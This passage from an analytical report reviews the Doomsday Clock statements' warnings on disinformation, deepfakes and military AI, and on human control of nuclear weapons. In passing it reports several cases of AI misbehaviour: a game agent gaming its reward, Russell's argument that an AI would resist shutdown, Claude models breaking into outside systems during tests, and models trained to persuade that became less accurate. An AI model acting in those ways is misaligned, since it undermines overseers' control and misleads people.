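It is much less clear whether any of this disinformation changed a military or political decision. Khan and colleagues write that online disinformation fed into real escalation, and cite fact-checkers who saw a pattern in its timing, but they do not identify an order that a false report caused. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) was more careful in 2025, saying that strikes on nuclear-related military sites and third-party disinformation "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". ThePrint quoted this under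 a stronger headline, *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*.

*Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a SIPRI paper by Wan (2026), argues that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled" into a longer conflict, but treats its power to upset the calculations of nuclear states as a risk for future crises. The paper's strongest evidence that disinformation burdened the military comes from the chief of India's Defence Staff, who said his forces had devoted substantial resources to countering false stories. An Indian newspaper headline that Wan cites put this at 15 percent of their time. That is a real burden in a four-day conflict, though it also means the forces were checking the stories.

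According to SIPRI's next yearbook, as quoted in The Tribune's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems*, both sides "took deliberate steps to keep the conflict at the conventional level". The leaders apparently managed to limit the war while their countries' television channels announced that enemy cities had fallen.

Public opinion could still have put pressure on the two governments. In *The role of misinformation in the India-Pakistan conflict* (Hindi, 2025), Joyojeet Pal of the University of Michigan warned that online nationalism can force governments to act. In *A Live-Streamed Crisis*, Ruhee Neog, who directs an Indian security institute, warned that a government that loses control of information may also find it harder to send clear signals to its adversary. She recalled a friend in Jammu who, during a blackout, was getting WhatsApp group messages urging people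 to hoard food and fuel, although neither was short. But she saw no evidence that governments had lost control of information altogether.

In most of the false stories, the audience's own side was winning. This could have made it harder for a government to stop fighting, or easier by letting it claim victory. Outsiders may never know which effect the stories had, because the records of such decisions are secret and, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), "unprecedented levels" of false information still obscured events weeks later.

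### Deepfakes and chatbots

The board's 2020 warning that deepfakes could hardly be detected has only partly held up. During the fighting, a doctored video showed a Pakistani military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Several news outlets published reports based on the video and then deleted them, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*. Analysts identified the video as fake, but ISD found that two of the most popular posts sharing it never received a Community Note, the user-written correction that X attaches to misleading posts. A fake video of Donald Trump threatening Pakistan received a note within a day, perhaps because more people know how Trump speaks.

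Most of the fakes did not require AI. Khan and colleagues found that recycled footage was the most common technique on both sides, although an AI-generated picture of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi was one of the most viral fakes, with 9.6 million views. The pattern was similar in elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the cases they examined from that year's elections were not meant to deceive, and that much of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

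AI may have more influence through conversation, which the board did not discuss. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which the board had worried about since 2019, had less effect. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and co-authors, found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points.

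These effects are larger than those of ordinary political advertising. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, so the experiments, like Loomba's, measure how persuasive the material is but not how many people would encounter it. A foreign government would still have to get voters to talk to the chatbot.

### What became of the remedies

The international rules that the board requested from 2018 to 2020 have not materialised. The closest equivalent, the European Union's Digital Services Act, is regional. It requires large platforms to assess and reduce threats to civic discourse that arise from their services. The first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for its misleading "verified" badges, its advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers data, not for any false post. The badges still matter in a crisis. Of 437 misleading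 posts on X that Khan and colleagues examined from the India–Pakistan fighting, 179 came from verified accounts.

The United States, by contrast, cut back its work against foreign influence and disinformation. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and in April the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center, which had tracked foreign disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the office of censoring Americans. Lin had foreseen this conflict with domestic speech.

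According to ISD, the companies also handed more of the work to users. X dropped its labels for state-affiliated media in 2023, and in January 2025 Meta announced it would replace professional fact-checkers with a user-driven system. Such systems have struggled to keep up with a war. Only 73 of those 437 posts carried a Community Note, and the Pakistani government's video game clip got its note more than 20 hours late.

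The penalties that the board once favoured also have a poor record. Governments can use misinformation laws against people who correct official lies. *Misinformed about misinformation*, an article in a Harvard journal, reports that governments have used these laws to arrest or imprison more than 120 journalists since 2016.

### Which links hold

The claim that a false report can reach a huge audience with little money or effort is well supported, since a single anonymous account can now put one in front of millions of people in a day. The claim that false or misleading messages can change people's intentions about their health is also well supported. The idea that foreign campaigns change many votes has much less support, and the best study of the 2016 US election, which looked at Twitter, points against it. Research has also weakened the claim that algorithms drive ordinary users to extremes.

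The evidence here does not test whether misleading citizens causes climate policy to fail, or whether a false report can lead to a nuclear decision. The events of May 2025 showed that the conditions for the latter can occur together, including ministers and broadcasters believing fakes in the middle of a war. But there is no known case of a fake changing what either government did with its weapons. That this crisis stayed conventional does not show that the next one will, particularly if leaders have less time to check reports.

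## What the statements said about AI, autonomous weapons and other new technologies

The board warned briefly about AI or autonomous weapons in five of the six statements. Its main passages on AI, in 2019 and 2020, were four sentences each. The warnings became more urgent until January 2020 and then almost stopped.

### From self-driving cars to "kill" decisions

In the 2017 statement of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, only Rachel Bronson's foreword mentioned "artificial intelligence". The board wrote of "autonomous machine systems", gave self-driving cars as a useful example, and warned that without good governance such systems could become an existential threat "in coming decades". It found lethal autonomous weapons "particularly worrisome" because they would make "kill" decisions without human input or supervision. The board didn't explain how these weapons could endanger humanity.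 Drones that pick their own targets can kill the wrong people, but to threaten civilisation they would have to be used in enormous numbers or set off a larger war.

In its 2018 statement the board treated the danger as a present one, writing that autonomous weapons, hacking and synthetic biology "already pose potential global security risks". In 2017 it had called the threats from emerging technologies "limited at the current time". It cited no new weapon or incident to justify the change, only the faster pace of technology. It also called for "strong public institutions and new management regimes", much as it had asked countries in 2017 to create institutions to deal with the misuse of new technologies.

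The Bulletin's 2019 statement devoted a paragraph to AI, which the board described as advancing at a "rapid and largely unmanaged pace". Autonomous weapons were still the board's main worry, but it now also expected AI to have growing military, economic and social effects. It wanted the international community to develop a "cooperative system" to promote AI's benefits and limit its harms, but did not say who would run the system or what it could forbid.

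The board ended each statement with a list of actions for leaders and citizens. The lists from 2019 to 2022 did not mention AI, although they covered matters as specific as China's overseas investments and the NATO-Russia Council.

### The argument about speed

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gave its strongest warning in its 2020 statement. The board described AI's progress as "frenzied" and wrote that militaries were now using it in command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. It said research and experience had shown that these systems were vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. The board gave no example, but researchers had found that a few stickers on a stop sign could make image-recognition software read it as a speed limit. Because of AI's "known shortcomings", the board insisted that humans keep firm control of nuclear command.

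The board also expected hypersonic weapons to "severely limit response times". Because they can probably carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, a country under attack might not know which kind was coming. The board saw a general trend towards "complex, high-tech, highly automated, high-speed warfare" that could end in global catastrophe.

Faster missiles and more automation fit into a single argument, though the board never explicitly connected them. When a warning system reports an incoming missile, leaders have to establish whether the report is true and whether the warhead is nuclear, then decide how to respond before it lands. Faster missiles leave them less time, which gives them more reason to hand some of this work to software. But the software may be wrong, or an adversary may have deceived it, and the leaders have little time to find out. If the other side has automated its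 own warnings, it may detect their precautions and take them for preparations to attack. In the Bulletin's 2021 statement, the board described one way such a crisis could end, with a country mistaking a conventional cruise missile for a nuclear one and striking first.

People have caught such errors before. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles when sunlight on clouds set off a false warning. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. Under the board's scenario, an officer in his position might have less than the few minutes he had to think.

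The claim about hypersonic missiles is the weakest part of the argument. They are not faster than long-range ballistic missiles, and the board had noted in 2017 that those already left leaders a "very short time" to respond. Hypersonic missiles fly lower, so ground radar detects them later, and they can change course, so their target stays uncertain. These differences matter most at regional distances and for countries that, unlike the United States and Russia, have no satellites to detect launches.

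Automation can also give leaders more time, if software takes seconds to sort data that would take analysts minutes. The effect on nuclear risk therefore depends on which tasks a military automates and how well people can check the results. The board's rule that humans must stay in control guards against a machine launching weapons by itself, but it offers much less protection when a president has to decide within minutes based on a machine's mistaken assessment.

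### Two years with little about AI

The board mentioned neither AI nor autonomous weapons in its January 2021 statement. The timing was odd, because in 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent text, and DeepMind's AlphaFold had made a breakthrough in predicting protein structures. The board gave no reason for dropping the subject, but the pandemic was probably why.

In the 2022 statement of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI reappeared only as a surveillance tool. China had used Uyghurs in Xinjiang to test systems meant to detect emotions from faces, and was seeking standards for facial recognition that could distinguish people by ethnic group. The board wrote that widespread use of such technology would threaten human rights and therefore "civilization as we know and practice it". This wording is close to the board's 2017 definition of an existential threat,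 though the board did not use that term. The 2022 statement did not return to autonomous weapons.

The statements also covered biology, hacking and space. On biology, they discussed the gene-editing tool Crispr, then the first editing of human genomes in China, which they called a "signal event" of 2018, and later the danger that states would disguise weapons research as preparation for pandemics. On hacking, the 2018 statement warned about the "Internet of Things", which included systems that control power grids and finance and had access to more than 20 billion personal devices. The 2019 statement added that sabotage of these networks could be severe enough to provoke a military response, possibly a nuclear one. The 2022 statement cited a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company that paid $4.4 million to get its system running again. In space, Russia had destroyed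 one of its own satellites with a missile in November 2021, and the debris passed dangerously close to the International Space Station.

The warnings about autonomous weapons were more abstract than these. The board never named a weapon, a battle or an accident, so readers had little to help them judge how near the danger was.

The board's membership may explain some of this. The 2020 document lists two people who were not on the board a year earlier. Robert Latiff is a retired Air Force major general and the author of *Future War*, a book on how technology will change warfare. Asha George directs a commission on biodefence. The board wrote its strongest passage on military AI that year, and its coverage of biology grew over the next two. But neither Latiff's biography nor that of Herb Lin, the cyber specialist, mentions research on AI. The two men were better placed to consider how armies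 and hackers might use AI than to judge how it might fail or how far it might advance.

### What the statements left out

None of the six statements discusses AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, or AI that is more capable than people. The 2020 statement comes closest with the phrase "marginally controlled AI development", but the board seems to have meant weak regulation. In all the board's examples, people either use AI for harmful purposes or trust it with decisions it should not make.

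AI safety researchers were worried about these dangers too. In February 2018 a group that included researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which warned about automated hacking, drone attacks and propaganda. Safety researchers were also studying how AI could go wrong without anyone intending harm. In December 2016, a month before the 2017 statement, OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game. OpenAI wanted the program to win races but rewarded it for points. The boat learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

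This is harmless in a game, but in *Human Compatible* (2019) the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that it would be dangerous in a very capable machine, because a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Russell also campaigned against autonomous weapons, so the two concerns were compatible. In *The Precipice*, published two months after the 2020 statement, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI with the wrong aims would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He estimated about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, which the board had given priority over AI.

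Ord's figures are personal judgements, and many AI researchers thought such fears premature. But concern extended beyond a few institutes. When Katja Grace and co-authors surveyed more than 350 machine-learning researchers in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI as capable as humans would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. By the one-in-a-hundred standard Jerry Brown used to defend the Clock, the statements should have at least mentioned this possibility.

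*2022 Doomsday Clock Announcement* (2022), a comment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk on the day of the 2022 setting, named both machine learning and anti-satellite weapons as technologies that strained confidence in "any semblance of control". It went further than the board did that year, but was no more specific about how people might lose control.

### AI in the statements after 2022

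The board moved the Clock to 90 seconds to midnight in January 2023, mainly because of Russia's war in Ukraine. It left the time there in 2024, then moved it to 89 seconds in 2025 and 85 seconds in January 2026, the closest the Clock has ever been to midnight.

In the Bulletin's *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the board called the advance of generative AI the year's most significant development in disruptive technology. It acknowledged, for the first time in these statements, that some respected experts feared an existential risk from AI itself. The board wrote that this point was "highly contested" because others considered the risk speculative and a distraction from present harms.

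In the board's own view, AI can do physical harm only if it is connected to devices that act on the physical world. Connecting ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button would threaten humanity, but the board saw the nuclear weapons, not the AI, as the source of that threat. It concluded that the danger lies in "bad human decisions" to put AI in control of important systems.

This argument is sound if people decide what an AI system can reach. It is weaker for software that can write code and use the internet, because such a system may find connections that nobody meant to give it. In 2026, for example, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, as their developer, Anthropic, reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). None of the 2017–2022 statements described this kind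 of risk.

By 2024 the board had more concrete evidence about weapons. It reported that the United States planned to deploy thousands of autonomous, non-nuclear weapon systems within two years. In the Bulletin's *Closer than ever* (2025), the board wrote that militaries had used AI for targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East, and warned that AI could help terrorists or states design biological weapons against which no countermeasures exist.

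The opening paragraph of the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists AI alongside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. Two of its recommended actions now concern AI: measures to stop people from using it to create biological threats, and talks between the United States, Russia and China about its military use, particularly in nuclear command and control. The board still wrote about misuse, inaccuracy and excessive trust in AI, and did not discuss systems with aims of their own.

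### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have accepted part of the board's 2020 demand. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to the statement, which has no means of verification and covers only the decision, not the analysis on which a leader would base it. American policy was already broader. In the Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out.

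By 2026 the board was also concerned about the use of AI in the analysis behind nuclear decisions, which its 2020 argument had not covered. The Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026) reported that the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, had said a human would always make the final decision but that AI might conceivably become part of the systems that support it. The board replied that even with a human making the final decision, relying too heavily on "black-box systems", whose workings people cannot inspect, could be a serious danger.

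### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have made less progress on autonomous weapons in general. They began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The board never mentioned these talks in its early warnings about autonomous weapons, even when it asked for new institutions.

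On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, arguing that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

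The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the experts will "elaborate" a text, again by consensus. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, said the efforts had "run aground". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules.

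The result keeps the main military powers in the process but gives them another chance to block a treaty in 2028. The states that want a treaty could write one elsewhere without them, as other countries did with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The board said at the time that such a ban would be "merely symbolic" without the countries that have the weapons. An autonomous weapons treaty written this way would not bind the United States and Russia, which blocked the mandate in Geneva. It might still achieve more than the nuclear ban, because many other countries could build autonomous weapons and the treaty could restrain those that joined.
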